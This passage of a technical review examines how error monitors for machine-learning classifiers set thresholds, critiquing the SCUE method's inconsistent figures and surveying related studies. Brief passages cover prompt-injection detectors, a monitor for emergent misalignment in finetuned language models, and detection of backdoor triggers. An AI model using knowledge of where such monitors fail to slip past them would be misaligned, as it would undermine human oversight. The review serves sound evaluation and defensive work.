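Any procedure of this kind needs examples of bad data, but a monitor is supposed to protect against conditions that its developers didn't anticipate. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and two co-authors tested how much this matters. They built 24 monitors by combining three collections of small images, two network architectures and four monitoring methods. They tested each one against nine threats: three sets of unfamiliar objects, three kinds of altered image (brightened, pixelated and blurred) and three kinds of deliberate manipulation.

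For each monitor and threat, the threshold was tuned on four different datasets. The first contained only ordinary test images, including those the classifier got wrong. The second added examples of the threat the monitor would face, the third added examples of the eight other threats instead, and the fourth added examples of all nine. This made 24 × 9 × 4 = 864 experiments.

Dang and colleagues first chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall (the share of wrong answers that the monitor rejects) and precision (the share of its rejections that are wrong answers). In 116 experiments, this produced a monitor that rejected everything. Such a monitor has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of wrong answers in the data. If 80% of the tuning data are wrong answers, its F1 score is 2 × 0.8/(1 + 0.8), or about 0.89, which looks excellent. The same monitor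 would be useless in ordinary operation, where most of the answers it rejected would be right.

They tried two remedies. One balanced the tuning data before calculating F1. The other maximised the geometric mean of recall and specificity (the share of right answers that the monitor accepts). This mean is zero for a monitor that rejects everything. Thresholds chosen with balanced F1 generally caught more errors, while those chosen with the geometric mean generally accepted more right answers. The threshold therefore depended on the developers' choice of formula, even with identical data and scores.

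The best thresholds came from tuning on ordinary data plus examples of the threat the monitor would later face. Dang and colleagues consider it unrealistic to have such examples, because developers who had them would normally use them to train the classifier. Examples of the eight other threats were no substitute. When all eight were in the tuning data, adding the relevant threat made no significant difference, presumably because the others diluted it. For unforeseen threats, they recommend tuning on ordinary data alone, with the geometric mean as the tuning metric. This did better than tuning with generic threats and balanced F1 when judged by the geometric mean, and about equally well when judged by F1.

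The experiments used small images and classifiers that were already old in 2024, so the exact rankings may not hold for newer models. But the problem they showed doesn't depend on the model's age. A threshold separates right from wrong answers in the tuning data, and a new threat can shift the scores of both.

### What AUROC leaves out

Researchers usually compare monitors with metrics that don't require a threshold. The most common is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the errors caught against the false alarms at every possible threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a more alarming score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 means chance performance, and 1 means perfect separation.

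AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a monitor gives three right answers scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and three wrong ones 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.35 separates the right answers from the wrong ones. If dusk raises every score by 0.3, the AUROC is still 1, but the same threshold now rejects all six answers. A high AUROC means that good thresholds exist for the test data, but developers can't learn from it where those thresholds are or whether they will shift when conditions change.

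Dang and colleagues give a real example in which one monitor faces one type of manipulated image. The AUROC is 0.848 in every row, because only the threshold differs:

| Tuning data | Measure used for tuning | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Balanced F1 | 97.1% | 54.9% |
| Ordinary and same threat | Balanced F1 | 90.9% | 68.1% |
| Ordinary and other threats | Balanced F1 | 93.7% | 64.9% |
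| Ordinary | Geometric mean | 90.9% | 68.1% |
| Ordinary and same threat | Geometric mean | 87.9% | 71.3% |
| Ordinary and other threats | Geometric mean | 61.3% | 84.3% |

Out of 1,000 wrong answers, the monitor in the first row would let 29 through, and the one in the last row would let 387 through. Dang and colleagues picked this case because the tuning sets differed so much. It shows how large the effect can be, not how large it usually is.

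AUROC can also lead to choosing the wrong monitor, because it averages over all thresholds, including those that produce far more false alarms than a system could tolerate. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) compares detectors for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a language model will read. The detectors that ranked prompts best overall were not always the best when the test allowed only a few false alarms.

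### Thresholds for language models

The same problem arises when developers use an uncertainty score to decide which of a language model's answers to withhold. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2025) tests 19 ways of calculating such a score. These are based on the probabilities of the words in the answer, comparisons between several answers to the same question, the model's internal state, or the model's own stated confidence.

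For each method, Bakman and colleagues used 500 labelled answers to find the threshold that should catch a given share of wrong answers. They then applied it to 1,000 other answers and measured the gap between the target and the share it caught. They repeated this for targets from 0 to 100% and averaged the gaps. An average gap of 0.1 means that the monitor missed its targets by ten percentage points on average, in either direction.

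With Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, the thresholds worked well when the calibration and test questions both came from a trivia quiz. The gap between the target and actual share of wrong answers caught was below 0.05 for 17 of the 19 methods. When the calibration questions were school mathematics problems instead, the gap for one method based on the model's internal state rose from 0.040 to 0.295. A developer who aimed to catch 80% of the wrong answers with that method might have caught only about half. The gap for a method that asks the model whether its answer is true rose from 0.035 to 0.255.

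The results for GPT-4o-mini, also from 2024, were less uniform. For 7 of the 16 methods, the gap was slightly smaller with mathematics problems than with trivia questions. But for one method trained on labelled answers, the gap rose from 0.048 to 0.289. Only four methods kept the gap below 0.1 for both models and every combination of questions. Three of them compare or group several sampled answers, and the fourth weights the words in the answer by their importance.

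Both models are well behind the current ones, and Bakman and colleagues call for tests on others. Later, *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) scored 11 newer language models for risky strategic behaviour. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the share of GLM-5's cases that counted as risky fell from 48.2% to 2.9%, but the ranking of the 11 models hardly changed.

*EAGer* (2025), by contrast, reports a stable threshold for a method that uses a language model's uncertainty to decide where to use more computation. Selecting the threshold from only ten example problems gave the same value in 27 of 30 repetitions, even when the examples were logic puzzles instead of mathematics problems. This check covered only one model, and a poor threshold there wastes computation or lowers accuracy but doesn't disable a safety alarm.

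### The case for a fixed rule

A fixed threshold has practical advantages. If a manufacturer records the batch, the reference sample and the threshold, an investigator can later recalculate the distance and check whether the alarm should have sounded. Before deployment, developers can run the same rule on labelled data and count its errors.

These advantages disappear if the rule changes from run to run. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) examined two systems that set their threshold from a random sample of the training data. Repeating the procedure could change the threshold enough to substantially affect which attacks the systems detected. The paper recommends choosing the validation data once and publishing the rule, the data and the resulting threshold. It also warns that data from a fixed period can be unrepresentative. In one dataset,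 12.5% of the validation connections were malicious, compared with 0.6% of the test connections.

*Q-SafeML* mentions that researchers have also proposed ways to adjust the threshold automatically. In a safety monitor, this could create a risk that a fixed threshold doesn't have. If fog thickens slowly and the threshold follows the recent distances, it may rise until fog no longer triggers the alarm.

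Some fixed thresholds are quite robust. *DetectViT* (2026) detects images with a hidden trigger that makes a classifier misbehave, and sets its thresholds from the mean and standard deviation of the scores on as few as 64 clean images. It worked consistently well whether those images showed food, flowers, pets or places. Its scores for clean images are roughly normally distributed, so a three-standard-deviation threshold is more reliable than it would be for the skewed distances that many monitors produce.

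Developers can check for this kind of stability by varying the threshold and repeating the test. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Anomaly Detection in Real-World Cloud Telemetry* (2026) did so for a detector of faults in cloud computers. Performance barely changed near the chosen value of 0.9973, but false alarms rose sharply at much lower thresholds. Such a test measures the effect of small errors in the threshold but not the effect of a change in the data. SafeML's *Tutorial* leaves it to developers to evaluate several batch sizes and thresholds for each application.

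A bounded score doesn't remove the need for these checks. Farhad and colleagues write that SCUE makes various design decisions unnecessary, but its curve still depends on the batch size, the features, the distance measure and the corrupted images used to fit it. A system that acts on the score also needs a cut-off, which developers can pick by hand or derive from how serious different mistakes are. The score changes the scale on which they choose it. They can debate whether a car should accept misreading 20% of signs, whereas few people could judge whether a Cramér-von Mises distance of 388 is acceptable.

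The monitor in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) predicts the percentage of misaligned answers that a language model will give after further training, then compares the prediction with a limit. Limits of 5% and 6% performed almost equally well on the calibration data, and the final monitor uses 6% because that limit missed fewer of the models that counted as dangerous. But the limit also defines which models count as dangerous, so a model with 5.5% misaligned answers is dangerous under the 5% limit but not under the 6% limit. Because the prediction is a percentage, the developers could change the limit without refitting the monitor.

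## Fitting a curve from distance to expected error

SCUE replaces the threshold with a curve that predicts the share of wrong answers from the distance. Before deployment, developers assemble labelled batches that range from all answers right to all answers wrong, and measure how far each batch is from the reference sample. They fit the curve to these measurements and store its parameters. In operation, the monitor measures the distance of each new batch and reads the expected share of wrong answers off the curve, so it needs no labels.

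### Producing enough errors

A good classifier makes too few mistakes for developers to fit such a curve. Farhad and colleagues trained a 12-layer network that classified 99.6% of its validation images correctly. At that rate, developers would need about 12,500 images to find 50 misclassified ones, enough to fill one batch with only errors. Those errors would also come from familiar conditions, while the monitor has to detect unfamiliar ones. Developers therefore have to cause errors, and the paper gives two ways to do so.

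One option is to corrupt the images. Farhad and colleagues picked half of the test images at random, then added only fog to a quarter of these, only frost to another quarter, and both to the remaining half. They used two corruptions so that the curve would not depend on a single one, though it still depends on the pair.

Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* describes the same method with a different network and 1,500 batches of 50 images. The batches need 75,000 images in total but draw on only half of a benchmark of about 52,000, so many images must appear in several batches. The 1,500 points on the graph therefore contain less information than 1,500 independent batches would.

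The other way is to leave out a class during training, as in *Keep your Distance*, and then calibrate on all classes. This suits data that can't be meaningfully corrupted. If the developers later deploy a model trained on every class, they would have to check that the curve still applies, because it was fitted using a different model.

### The batch-building algorithm, line by line

The algorithm takes the calibration images, a list ŷ that marks each of the classifier's answers as right (1) or wrong (0), the batch size n and a number of batches m. Its lines do the following:

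- **Lines 1 and 2** create two empty collections, C for the batches and A for their accuracies.
- **Line 3** starts an outer loop.
- **Line 4** counts i from 0 to m.
- **Line 5** sets r = i/m, the share of right answers that the batch should contain.
- **Line 6** draws r × n images that the classifier got right, rounded up.
- **Line 7** draws (1 − r) × n images that it got wrong, also rounded up.
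- **Line 8** combines and shuffles the two groups and adds the batch to C.
- **Line 9** adds r to A.
- **Lines 10 to 12** close the loops and return C and A.

With n = 50 and m = 10, for example, i = 3 gives a batch with 15 right answers and 35 wrong ones.

A program that copied these lines exactly would never finish, because the outer loop has no exit condition. Counting from 0 to m also produces m + 1 batches instead of m. Rounding up twice can make a batch too large. For example, with n = 50 and m = 100, the batch for i = 1 contains 1 right answer and 50 wrong ones. If the outer loop runs more than once, A must be a list, because a set would keep only one copy of each ratio while the batches accumulated. The shuffling has no effect on a distance computed over the whole batch, because an ECDF doesn't depend on the order of the values.

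A more serious problem is that the algorithm defines r as the share of right answers, but in the formula it is supposed to implement, Farhad and colleagues divide the images by whether they fall inside the operational design domain. Dividing the images by correctness gives the same two groups only if the classifier gets every image inside the domain right and every image outside it wrong.

The paper's figures suggest that r doesn't match the network's share of wrong answers. The network's accuracy on the corrupted test set was 64%. If half of those images were clean and the network classified 99.6% of the clean ones correctly, it must also have classified about 28% of the corrupted ones correctly. A batch of corrupted images would then have an inaccuracy of about 72%, but an algorithm that sorted images by domain would record 100%. Developers can avoid this discrepancy by storing the measured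 share of wrong answers instead of r.

Sorting images by correctness makes a half-wrong batch from a mix of images that were easy for the classifier and images that were hard for it, whereas real fog would probably make all 50 somewhat harder. The two batches could have the same inaccuracy but different distances. Checking the fitted curve on batches assembled without regard to correctness would show whether this matters.

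### The quadratic and logarithmic fits

For the ECDF-based distances, Farhad and colleagues fitted a quadratic:

u(d) = a + bd + cd²

Here d is the distance and u(d) is the predicted inaccuracy. The least-squares method finds the a, b and c that minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed inaccuracy. Farhad and colleagues also tried higher-degree polynomials, but found that these reduced the root-mean-square error (RMSE, the typical size of a prediction error) too little to justify the extra complexity. On the batches used for fitting, the RMSE can only fall or stay the same as the degree rises, so developers should compare degrees on separate batches.

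A quadratic did not fit the Epps-Singleton statistic W₂. Farhad and colleagues tried an S-shaped curve and a logarithm, and chose the logarithm:

u(W₂) = a × log(W₂ + b) + c

This curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. If b is 0, an increase in W₂ from 10 to 20 adds as much to the score as an increase from 100 to 200. Farhad and colleagues concede that neither curve is objectively best, but they prefer the logarithm because it is more conservative.

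The reported quality of these fits doesn't add up. For the logarithm, the paper gives an RMSE of 0.3313 and an R² of 0.8081. R² is the share of the variation that a curve explains, and the usual definition is

R² = 1 − RMSE²/variance

For both figures to be correct, the observed inaccuracies would need a variance of about 0.57, but numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25. The figures for the S-shaped curve (0.3399 and 0.6221) conflict in the same way.

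The difference determines whether the curve is useful. If the inaccuracies are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a monitor that predicts 0.5 for every batch has an RMSE of about 0.29. An RMSE of 0.33 would make the logarithmic curve worse than that constant prediction, while an R² of 0.81 would correspond to an RMSE of about 0.13.

### Clipping and monotonicity

A fitted curve can produce values below 0 or above 1. Farhad and colleagues therefore clip the score at the smallest and largest calibration distances, but their printed equation has the wrong inequality sign in its second case (x is the distance of the batch):

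| Score | Condition as printed | Condition as described in the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x > largest distance | x > largest distance |
| 0 | x > smallest distance | x < smallest distance |
| Fitted curve | otherwise | otherwise |

A program that followed the printed version would give a score of 0 to every distance between the smallest and the largest, the whole range the curve was fitted on.

The corrected rule still doesn't guarantee a score between 0 and 1. Take an invented curve, calibrated on distances from 0.1 to 0.5:

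u(d) = −0.2 + 1.5d + 1.8d²

The table compares it with two alternatives. One clips the output, replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. The other is an invented logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(4 − 12d)).

| Distance | Quadratic | With the paper's rule | With the output clipped | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0 | 0.06 |
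| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.55 | 1.17 | 1 | 1 | 0.93 |

The paper's rule does not adjust the curve at a distance of 0.1 because that distance is within the calibrated range, so the score is −0.03. The score stays negative up to a distance of about 0.117. Clipping the output at zero prevents these negative scores.

Farhad and colleagues require the score to rise with distance, but clipping doesn't ensure this. Another invented curve, −0.7 + 8d − 10d², stays between 0 and 1 over the same range, but it peaks at 0.9 for a distance of 0.4 and falls to 0.8 at 0.5. Just beyond 0.5, the rule makes the score jump to 1. A quadratic can bend back like this when the inaccuracies level off at large distances. Its slope, b + 2cd, changes at a constant rate, so developers only need to check that the slope isn't negative at either end of the range.

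Isotonic regression avoids the problem by fitting the best curve that never falls. It sorts the batches by distance and averages neighbouring inaccuracies that are in the wrong order. If the inaccuracies in order of distance are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6, it replaces the middle two with 0.25 each. The fitted values stay within the range of the observed inaccuracies, but the curve rises in steps, which may reflect chance when there are few batches. Logistic regression gives a smooth curve that always lies between 0 and 1 and rises as long as the coefficient of the distance is positive, but it assumes a particular S-shape. In the example, it gives 0.93 at a distance of 0.55, where there are no calibration data, while the paper's rule gives the more cautious value of 1. Developers can use the logistic curve inside the calibrated range and the paper's rule outside it.

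The ends of that range are uncertain, because each comes from a single extreme batch. Adding calibration batches can only widen the range, so a distance that scores 1 today might score 0.9 after the developers collect more data.

### What the curve estimates

SCUE estimates inaccuracy, not the likelihood of out-of-distribution samples. Its curve gives the average inaccuracy of the *calibration* batches at each distance. Farhad and colleagues chose these batches so that their accuracy ranged evenly from 100% to 0%, but a car will mostly encounter batches that its classifier labels accurately. This difference affects the score whenever accurately and inaccurately labeled batches can have the same distance.

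Suppose, as an invented example, that there are only two kinds of batch. In good batches, 5% of the answers are wrong, and one in ten has a distance near 0.3. In bad batches, 60% of the answers are wrong, and six in ten have a distance near 0.3. If the calibration set contains equal numbers of both, the average inaccuracy at that distance is

(0.1 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.6)/(0.1 + 0.6) ≈ 0.52

If 98% of the batches on the road are good, the average for the same classifier at the same distance is only about 0.11, so the score is almost five times too high. A cautious developer might accept that, but the score would not be calibrated for the road. Developers could correct it by weighting each kind of calibration batch by how often it occurs in operation, if they knew those frequencies.

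### Does distance determine error?

Even with perfect weights, the curve is useful only if the relation between distance and error stays the same after deployment. A harmless shift can break it. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, give a simple proof for forecasting models that standardise their input, which means that they subtract the mean of the recent readings, divide by the standard deviation, and reverse both steps after making the forecast. For such a model f and any positive a,

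f(ax + b) = a × f(x) + b

Suppose the model forecasts 130 vehicles on a road and 125 arrive. If every reading and the true outcome rise by 1,000, the forecast becomes 1,130 and the outcome 1,125. The error is still 5, but the Wasserstein distance between the old and new readings is 1,000. The distance can grow without limit while the error stays the same.

Bishi and colleagues then tested two pretrained forecasting models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, on three sets of road-traffic data. They compared weekdays with weekends, peak hours with off-peak hours, and one group of sensors with another, which made nine shifts. In seven of them, the models' average error stayed about the same or fell. The results for one dataset, LargeST-SD, show how badly the distance can rank shifts:

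| Shift in LargeST-SD | Wasserstein distance | Change in error, Chronos-2 | Change in error, TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday to weekend | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
| Retained to held-out sensors | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |
| Peak to off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |

The smallest shift was the only one that made the forecasts worse. Across all nine shifts, the rank correlation between distance and change in error was −0.47, but nine points are too few for this to show that larger shifts reduce error (p = 0.20). The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and the difference in means did no better, and measuring distance on the standardised readings that the models receive did not help either. SCUE could have the same problem, since it relies on features from inside the classifier to make its distances more relevant.

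Some of the shifts are "harmless" only under certain measures of error. Off-peak roads carry fewer vehicles, so a forecast can miss by fewer vehicles and still have a larger relative error. Chronos-2's relative error rose by 63% in the off-peak hours of LargeST-SD. These results also come from forecasting models, and a traffic-sign classifier might behave differently. But *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for tables of income and hospital data. It calls distance "unsigned" because distance shows that the data differ but not whether the difference reduces accuracy, and it adds a second signal that estimates the change in accuracy.

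There is also evidence that distance can track performance. *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025) tested an agent trained to control traffic. With the number of vehicles fixed, fewer got through as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance from the training traffic grew. But the distance did not capture the effect of changing the number of vehicles. With the distribution fixed, the agent did best near the 4,000 vehicles it had trained with and worse with either more or fewer.

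No distance between inputs can detect a change in their correct labels. Suppose a new law changes the meaning of an existing road sign. Photographs of the sign look the same, so their distance from the training data doesn't change, but the classifier now misreads every one of them. If they make up 10 of the 50 images in a batch, at least 20% of the classifier's answers for that batch are wrong, and SCUE may still report 0. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) calls this kind of change "real concept drift", as opposed to "virtual drift", in which only the inputs change.

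### Why unlabelled data are not enough

A better distance measure would not solve this. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that unlabelled data don't determine a classifier's accuracy after a shift unless one restricts how the data can shift. They considered a case where two different ways of labelling the new inputs are both possible. Some classifier will be more accurate under one than under the other, but a method that has only the old labelled data and the new unlabelled inputs must give the same estimate for both, so it is wrong in at least one case.

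This can happen without anything as contrived as a new law. Suppose, to adapt an example from Garg and colleagues, that a car reports ice whenever a road sensor gives a high reading. In the test data, half the roads are icy, and the reading is high on 90% of icy roads and 30% of dry ones. The car is therefore wrong 20% of the time. After deployment, the share of high readings rises from 60% to 84%. There are two plausible explanations:

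- **The readings have changed, but each one means what it did before.** In the test data, 25% of high readings came from dry roads and 12.5% of low readings from icy ones. The new error rate is 0.84 × 0.25 + 0.16 × 0.125 = 23%.
- **There is more ice, but the sensor responds to ice as it did before.** A rise in the share of icy roads from 50% to 90% would produce exactly 84% high readings. The new error rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 12%.

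The sensor readings are identical in both cases, so no amount of unlabelled data can show whether the car has become slightly less reliable or much more so. Statisticians call the first case covariate shift and the second label shift. Someone who knows which one applies can calculate the error rate exactly, as above. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance commonly assume covariate shift.

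SCUE relies on a different assumption, that the relationship between distance and error will be the same in new conditions as in the fog and frost used for calibration. Garg and colleagues tested a similar assumption with a method called difference of confidences (explained below). They used labelled images of familiar kinds of animal to fit a line that predicts true accuracy from the method's estimates, then applied the line to new kinds within the same classes. The line reduced the average error of the estimates from 24.4 to 13.3 percentage points, but a method without a fitted line had an error of only 10.2.

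### Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

The methods in that comparison use the probabilities that the classifier assigns to its labels, not a distance between inputs. The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence. Farhad and colleagues consider confidence insufficient on its own because it comes from the same training data as the model and can share its biases. But confidence relates more directly to the classifier's answers than distance does.

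Suppose a classifier gets 95% of its calibration images right, with an average confidence of 97%, and its average confidence falls to 80% in fog. The simplest method uses the average confidence in fog as the estimated accuracy, which gives 80%. Difference of confidences (DoC) subtracts the 17-point drop in confidence from the known accuracy of 95%, which gives 78%. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of calibration images below it equals the error rate, 5%. If 27% of the foggy images fall below that threshold, the estimated accuracy is 73%.

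In 2022, Garg and colleagues compared these methods with a fourth, which trains two models and uses the rate at which they disagree. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy in percentage points, after a standard adjustment of the confidences:

| Images | Average confidence | DoC | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificially corrupted | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
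| ImageNet, newly collected or redrawn | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Living-17, familiar kinds of animal | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new kinds of animal | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

ATC was the most accurate in each case, but all four methods did much worse on new kinds of animal. As the proof implies, a method that works for one type of shift can fail for another.

Later work found that ATC's reliability also depends on the model. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared how closely 12 scores followed accuracy on corrupted images. ATC had an R² of 0.98 for one network on corrupted ImageNet images but only 0.41 for another, ConvNeXt. Confidence can be misleading when a network assigns nearly every image to the same class with high confidence. Deng and colleagues therefore recommend a score that also measures how widely the predictions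 are spread across the classes.

This score, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the singular values of the table of predicted probabilities, scaled so that its maximum is 1. For four images and two classes, it is 1 if the classifier is certain and assigns two images to each class, 0.71 if it is certain but assigns all four to one class, and 0.5 if it gives each class a probability of 50% for every image. Average confidence is the same in the first two cases. The nuclear norm had an average R² of 0.98 across all the tests, compared with 0.89 for ATC. Unlike ATC, it isn't an estimate of accuracy, so developers would have to fit a curve to it, as they do for SCUE.

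The nuclear norm also assumes that the images show a variety of classes. Deng and colleagues found it less reliable when some classes were much more common than others, whereas average confidence and DoC remained reliable. A car's camera could easily produce such a batch. If 50 consecutive frames show the same sign and the classifier classifies them all correctly with complete certainty, the nuclear norm for 43 classes is only 0.15.

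Uneven classes also affect the other methods, because a network tends to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) adjusted the confidences separately for each class. Over 197 shifts in ordinary photographs and images of skin lesions, this reduced the average error of ATC from 4.4 to 3.5 percentage points. When they combined ATC with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, the error fell from 4.5 to 2.9 points. But when the test images came only from the two rarest classes, the average error was still 21.7 points after the adjustment, down from 27.0.

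Another way to handle shifting predictions is to compare them with the mix of labels in the training data. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) tested this for radar. Most estimates were within ten percentage points of the true error rate, and the estimates were less sensitive than average confidence to changes in the predicted labels.

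None of these studies tested SCUE, so they don't show which approach would work better on a car. The confidence-based methods need the classifier's probabilities, which a sealed product may not provide. Like SCUE, they also can't detect changed labels, because a network that learned the old meaning of a road sign will be just as confident after the law changes.

The small batches that a car collects would limit the accuracy of any of these methods. The image benchmarks mostly use test sets with thousands of images, where chance affects the share of errors much less than it does in a batch of 50. If the classifier misreads 20% of signs in a certain kind of fog, the share it misreads in a batch of 50 will vary with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so even a method that gave the exact error rate would often differ from the batch's share by that much.

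## How well the fitted score has worked in tests

After fitting the curves to foggy and frosty traffic signs, Farhad and colleagues tested SCUE with the same network and batches of 50 images. They built three test sets from separate photographs. The first had fog and frost again, the second had frost and snow, and the third had blur from motion or an out-of-focus lens. The blurred set best matches a monitor's intended use, because a car will meet conditions that its developers didn't calibrate for.

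### Rejected, falsely rejected and missed batches

Farhad and colleagues fitted one curve for each of six distances. In each test, they rejected every batch with a score above 0.5, a cut-off that they describe as arbitrary. A rejection was false if less than half of the batch's answers were wrong. A miss was an accepted batch with more than half of its answers wrong. Each cell below gives rejections, false rejections and misses, in that order:

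| Distance | Fog and frost | Frost and snow | Two kinds of blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramér-von Mises | 9 / 3 / 2 | 12 / 6 / 2 | 15 / 7 / 0 |
| Anderson-Darling | 10 / 4 / 2 | 16 / 10 / 2 | 15 / 7 / 0 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 11 / 0 / 1 | 14 / 7 / 3 | 13 / 5 / 0 |
| Wasserstein | 14 / 7 / 2 | 20 / 13 / 1 | 16 / 8 / 0 |
| Epps-Singleton | 11 / 4 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 4 | 16 / 9 / 0 |
| DTS | 17 / 9 / 1 | 19 / 14 / 3 | 23 / 17 / 1 |

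The Kolmogorov-Smirnov version looks best. On fog and frost, all 11 of its rejections were correct, but it missed one bad batch. On blur, it missed no bad batches, but 5 of its 13 rejections were false. DTS did worst on blur, with 17 false rejections out of 23.

However, the table contradicts itself. All six versions scored the same batches, and whether a batch is bad depends only on the classifier's errors. The number of bad batches equals the correct rejections plus the misses, so it should be the same for every distance. Simple arithmetic on the published figures gives different totals:

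| Test set | Cramér-von Mises | Anderson-Darling | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Wasserstein | Epps-Singleton | DTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog and frost | 8 | 8 | 12 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Frost and snow | 8 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Two kinds of blur | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

The largest discrepancy is in the best result, Kolmogorov-Smirnov on fog and frost. Its figures imply 12 bad batches (11 rejections − 0 false rejections + 1 missed bad batch), while three other distances imply 8. One wrong entry could explain the gap, because the total would be 8 if 4 of the 11 rejections were false instead of none. The result would then be identical to that of Epps-Singleton. The paper doesn't give enough information to check this, so the reported absence of false rejections on familiar corruptions is doubtful.

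Even if the table were correct, eight bad batches would be a small sample. A monitor that catches eight out of eight could still miss up to 31% of such batches, at 95% confidence. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because Farhad and colleagues cut the test batches with a sliding window, so neighbouring batches may share images. They also report only some of their runs and refer readers to a code repository for the rest.

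Across the six versions, 45 of 72 rejections were correct on fog and frost, compared with 35 of 91 on frost and snow and 45 of 98 on blur, where there was only one miss. The scores therefore seem to have been too high more often than too low under unfamiliar corruptions. For a car, that is the safer error, though it causes false alarms. The six versions were tested on the same batches, so these totals are weaker evidence than they would be if each version had been tested on separate batches.

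Farhad and colleagues describe the Kolmogorov-Smirnov version as consistently the most conservative, meaning that it rejects little. Their table supports this only for blur, because the Cramér-von Mises version rejected fewer batches on the other two sets. They also suggest that conservative versions could suit uses where a false negative is much worse than a false positive, such as detecting attacks. If a positive is an alarm, conservative versions would suit these uses poorly, because a monitor that rejects little will tend to miss more.

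### The comparison with distance thresholds

Farhad and colleagues then compared SCUE with SafeML's thresholds on the fog and frost set. They used both the thresholds published in *Keep your Distance* and others that they retuned for this data.

Their description of the cut-offs is inconsistent. The text gives an uncertainty cut-off of 0.6 for SCUE, but the table headings give 0.5 and 0.4. The headings are probably right. The text also treats 0.6 as the boundary of acceptable batches, and a batch with an accuracy of 0.6 has an inaccuracy of 0.4. The column for 0.5 repeats the earlier results. The others are as follows, again with rejections, false rejections and misses:

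| Distance | SCUE above 0.4 | Published threshold | Retuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramér-von Mises | 125 / 16 / 23 | 0 / 0 / 104 | 3 / 1 / 103 |
| Anderson-Darling | 133 / 19 / 21 | 61 / 53 / 102 | 7 / 5 / 103 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 139 / 16 / 15 | 89 / 72 / 97 | 0 / 0 / 104 |
| Wasserstein | 129 / 20 / 27 | 517 / 353 / 0 | 71 / 61 / 100 |
| Epps-Singleton | 154 / 35 / 23 | not given | not given |
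| DTS | 137 / 27 / 29 | not given | 42 / 37 / 102 |

With the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, SCUE caught 123 bad batches and missed 15, while the retuned threshold caught none. At face value, SCUE did much better, but the total of caught and missed bad batches ranges from 104 to 164 across the monitors, which supposedly all faced the same set.

A well-placed distance threshold must do exactly as well as SCUE, because SCUE is supposed to rise with distance and so every cut-off on the score corresponds to a threshold on the distance. If a distance of 0.2 gives a score of 0.4, for example, rejecting scores above 0.4 is the same as rejecting distances above 0.2.

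So a stricter threshold can only shorten the list of rejected batches. The Wasserstein version of SCUE rejected 129 batches, 20 of them falsely. A threshold that rejected only the 71 most distant batches could therefore make at most 20 false rejections, but the table reports 61. The same contradiction appears for Anderson-Darling, Kolmogorov-Smirnov and DTS. The columns can't all come from the same distances, the same batches and the same definition of a bad batch, unless the fitted curves fall as the distance grows. Perhaps Farhad and colleagues computed the two sets of distances from different features.

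They conclude that SCUE's advantages become "much more prominent" when it is compared with the older method. The table can't support that as a claim about detection, because applying a curve to a distance adds no information. SCUE's more meaningful scale helps developers only if the scores match the errors, and neither table measures whether they do.

Most test batches were probably near the average, with few very good or very bad ones. In the Wasserstein result, the published threshold rejected 517 batches, so the test set contained at least that many. The classifier was right on 64% of one corrupted test set, so random batches of 50 from it would contain 18 wrong answers on average. About 1.5% of these batches would have more than 25 wrong answers, and about 23% would have more than 20. For 517 batches, that is about 8 and 118, close to the totals in the two tables.

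Farhad and colleagues mention the limited range of accuracies as a possible reason for the modest results of the Epps-Singleton version, but this limitation affects all six versions. In ordinary driving, a good classifier gets almost everything right, and the score should stay near 0. The experiment provides little evidence about that part of the scale, or about batches in which nearly every answer is wrong.

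### House numbers and street scenes

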